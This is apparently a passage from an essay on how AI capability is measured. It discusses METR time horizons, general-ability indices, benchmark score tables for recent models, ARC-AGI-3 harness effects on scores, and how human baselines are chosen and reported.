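With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* gets smaller, low scores pull the result down more. As *p* approaches zero, the result becomes the geometric mean, which is 60 per cent for the first model and zero for the second. The proposal is to look at the result across a range of values of *p* instead of choosing one.

That seems right for an employee who has to do a whole job alone, but it is too strict for a tool, because its users can make up for its weaknesses. For example, a company can give a model a database as long-term memory, much as people use diaries.

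The choice of abilities is also debatable. Psychologists identified them by studying how test scores vary among people, and the abilities of models may not divide up in the same way. The list leaves out physical skills, such as carrying a tray across a crowded room. That omission matters little in an IQ test because nearly everyone who takes one has these skills, but a model may lack them.

### Measuring difficulty in hours of human work

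METR measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each agent METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. Up to notation, the curve is:

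*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the agent's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the agent's chance of success is one half. If β is 1 and the horizon is four hours, the agent should succeed at 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks.

The hours in a horizon are the hours a person would need, and they serve only to rank tasks by difficulty. People often mistake the horizon for an agent's speed, or for how long it can keep working. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. Running the same model on a chip ten times as fast would not change its horizon, as long as no time limit had been cutting it off.

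In August 2025, METR measured GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest, so it didn't have an even chance at every task. The horizon of the best models had been doubling about every four months, and the tasks soon became too easy. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

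Near that limit, small decisions in the analysis have large effects. METR (2026) explains that fixing one modelling mistake lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent but barely changed those of older ones. The test conditions matter even more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post, puts that model's horizon at only about 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning. To get that estimate, the analysis had to add ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assume the model would fail them all.

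The human times also have problems. METR averages only the successful attempts, and its contractors start with no background on the project. An agent that completes a two-hour task is therefore being compared with a new hire, and someone who knew the code might finish the same task much sooner.

Equal steps on the chart aren't equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data from 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This doesn't affect which of two models is ahead, but it makes a steady doubling time harder to interpret.

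The greatest doubt is about work that a computer can't score. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR itself found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that horizons on real research work are far shorter than the chart suggests. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's data predicted.

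*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's updated set of tests in November. The set includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's time horizon is a good measure of how hard a well-specified programming task a model can manage, but it doesn't measure how much of a programmer's job the model can do.

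### Can one number be enough?

All these proposals have to deal with the fact that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others. In the simplest statistical model of this, every test draws on one general ability, *g*, to a different degree:

score on test *j* = λ*ⱼ* × *g* + everything specific to test *j*

If all the quantities are on a standard scale and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their λs. Two tests that each have λ = 0.9 would have a correlation of 0.81. When most correlations are that high, one number predicts fairly well how a model will do on tests it hasn't taken. That number is also less noisy than any single test, and researchers can keep using it when old tests become too easy, as Ho and colleagues did in the *Rosetta Stone* paper.

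A single index also makes it possible to calculate how quickly models are improving overall, which can't be done from fifty separate scores. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that, on Anthropic's own index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). But METR warned that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and may overstate the real improvement.

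Scores can also be correlated for reasons other than a general ability. Among children, shoe size correlates with reading ability, because older children have bigger feet and read better. Newer models have had more computation, better data and more training of every kind, so their scores in French and in programming can rise together even if the two skills have nothing else in common. The index then mostly measures how much effort has gone into a model, and it stops being useful once developers work on one skill and not another.

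Even a ranking of two models can depend on which tests are averaged. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* lists test scores from November 2026, including nine tests on which both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have scores.

| Test | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Programming by agents | 45.5% | 42.8% |
| Fixing software faults | 62.3% | 65.5% |
| Automating business tasks | 42.5% | 41.4% |
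| Independent scientific research | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 67.6% | 61.0% |
| Using a computer | 87.2% | 79.5% |
| Controlling simulated robots | 39.4% | 29.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 67.7% | 57.2% |
| Reading charts | 64.4% | 71.0% |
| **Average** | **59.5%** | **57.4%** |

Opus 5.5 wins overall and on six of the nine tests. But a laboratory that only cares about scientific research, reading charts and fixing software would do better with Astra, which averages 68.2 per cent on those three tests compared with 61.8 for Opus. Neither the overall average nor the three-test average is more correct. An index is a reasonable way to follow the whole field over several years, but a poor way to choose a model for a particular job.

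### Who counts as "a person"?

Psychologists and linguists who study children and animals distinguish competence, what someone is able to do in principle, from performance, what they do under the conditions of a test. A child who can't explain a rule of grammar, for example, may still follow it perfectly. The same distinction matters when comparing a model with people, and in 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied it to machines. Some images look like meaningless static to people, yet image recognition programs confidently label them as, say, an armadillo. The programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people were free to call the images static, so the difference didn't prove that the programs see nothing like we do. When Firestone and a colleague gave people a choice of labels as well, they usually picked the program's.

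A machine can behave like a person while solving a problem differently. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (2021), Funke, Borowski and colleagues trained a network to tell closed outlines from open ones. It seemed to have learned the idea of a closed shape, but further tests suggested that it could answer from small local details alone. Funke and colleagues warn that people readily assume a machine solves a problem the way they would.

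Comparing a model with people also requires deciding which people to test. In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from studies of AI models and found that many were neither rigorous nor clearly described. The choice of people can change the result. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people took one version of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97 and 98 per cent, but at least one of them solved each puzzle, so their combined score was 100 per cent. GPT-6.2 has scored 98.5 per cent on a similar set of puzzles, which is higher than either person's score but lower than their combined score.

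### One test, several winners

ARC-AGI-3 is an even better example because ARC Prize published so much about how it tested people and models. About 500 members of the public played the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among the players who finished it, which excludes anyone who gave up. Matching the baseline on every level gives a score of 100 per cent, so that score means doing as well as a typical successful player. OpenAI, which had an interest in the comparison, estimated from the game records that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public set. ARC Prize also states that people can solve 100 per cent of the games. Both figures can be right because different people solved different games.

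The model's score depends on the harness, the software that passes each move between the game and the model. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The alternative uses the developer's settings, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it gets too long.

| Comparison | Standard harness | Developer's settings |
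|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Against the average tester (about 48%) | Model ahead | Model ahead |
| Against a typical successful player (100%) | Person ahead | About level |
| Cost of a game | Person cheaper | Person cheaper |
| GPT-6.2 Astra against Claude Fable 5.2 | Fable ahead, 81.2 to 70.3 | Astra ahead, 100 to 97.7 |

The second row is approximate because the average tester's score comes from a different set of games. The cost row uses what ARC Prize paid participants, which was $12.78 for each game attempted plus $5 for each one completed. Astra's cheapest run with the developer's settings cost $17,332, which would have paid for about 970 completed games, probably more than ARC Prize has in the set. A person's pay is a better match for the model's price than the cost of powering a brain, because the model's price covers a company's chips, staff and profit.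 The electricity to power a brain for the length of a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

A person remembers what they were thinking one move ago without writing it down. The standard harness takes that away from a model, so the developer's settings arguably give it something that every human player had. By Firestone's standard, those settings are the better test of the model's capability. ARC Prize has good reasons to keep the standard harness, since it treats all companies' models alike and the foundation thinks a real AGI should manage with it. A third setup lets the model write and run its own programs while it plays, which Astra used to build maze solvers and other tools. The human players had no such tools, or even a notepad, so that score compares a model using a computer with people who had none.

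Comparing scores from different setups is more misleading than using either setup for both models. A widely repeated comparison put GPT-6 Astra at 99.9 per cent and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 7.8. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first figure came from OpenAI's settings and the second from the standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW had repeated the comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, still far above Sol's 7.8, but about 40 per cent of the apparent gap came from the software around the model.

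Time can reverse a result too, as in METR's earlier contest, which agents won at two hours and people won at 32.

### Brilliant at physics, average with a robot

The best models of late 2026 have very uneven abilities. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., October 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics that would typically take a world expert about a day or less. It got 49 of the final answers right, for under $3 each on average. Some of its answers had looked wrong at first because of mistakes in the human solutions. In November, Artificial Analysis asked language models to control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

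The scores of 98 per cent and 61 per cent aren't on the same scale, since either test could have been easier or harder. The contrast comes from how people would do on each task. Very few could solve even one of the physics problems, while most can easily walk about and pick things up. But they would be using their own bodies, and someone steering a robot by typed commands might also do badly. A fair comparison would need people to use the same controls.

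Moravec noticed the same pattern in the 1980s. Computers could play good draughts, but they couldn't match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution, which has refined animals' senses and movement for hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning for far less time. We find the older skills easy because so much of the brain is devoted to them. Language models get their advantage from text instead, in which people explain physics at length but rarely explain how to keep one's balance.

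These weaknesses can change quickly. On the test of simulated robots in Journal du Net's table, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, against 39.4 for Opus 5.5. Models acquire skills in such a different order from people that no single age or level of education describes them. Someone who hires a physicist can assume that the physicist can also find the laboratory and notice when an instruction makes no sense, but each of those abilities has to be tested separately in a model.

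### What a comparison has to state

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, covers much of what readers need to know about a human baseline. A report should say how many people took the test, what qualifications they had and how the testers recruited them. It should also describe the resources these people could use and any difference between their test and the model's. If it compares the model with anything other than people's average score, it should justify the choice. If there is no human baseline, it should explain why.

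To judge a claim about general capability, readers also need to know which ability the test is supposed to measure and how the tasks relate to that ability. They need the model's version, thinking setting, harness, number of attempts and cost, and what the testers did to keep the questions out of its training data. A margin of error helps too, because on a test of a hundred puzzles, a single puzzle changes the score by one point.

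GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on a set of unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games that ARC Prize keeps private. The run used the model's high thinking setting and OpenAI's own memory settings, and it cost $18,817. A score of 100 per cent means using no more moves on each level than the median person who finished it. The people tested were about 500 untrained members of the public, who played without notes or programs. ARC Prize doesn't call the model an AGI, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.
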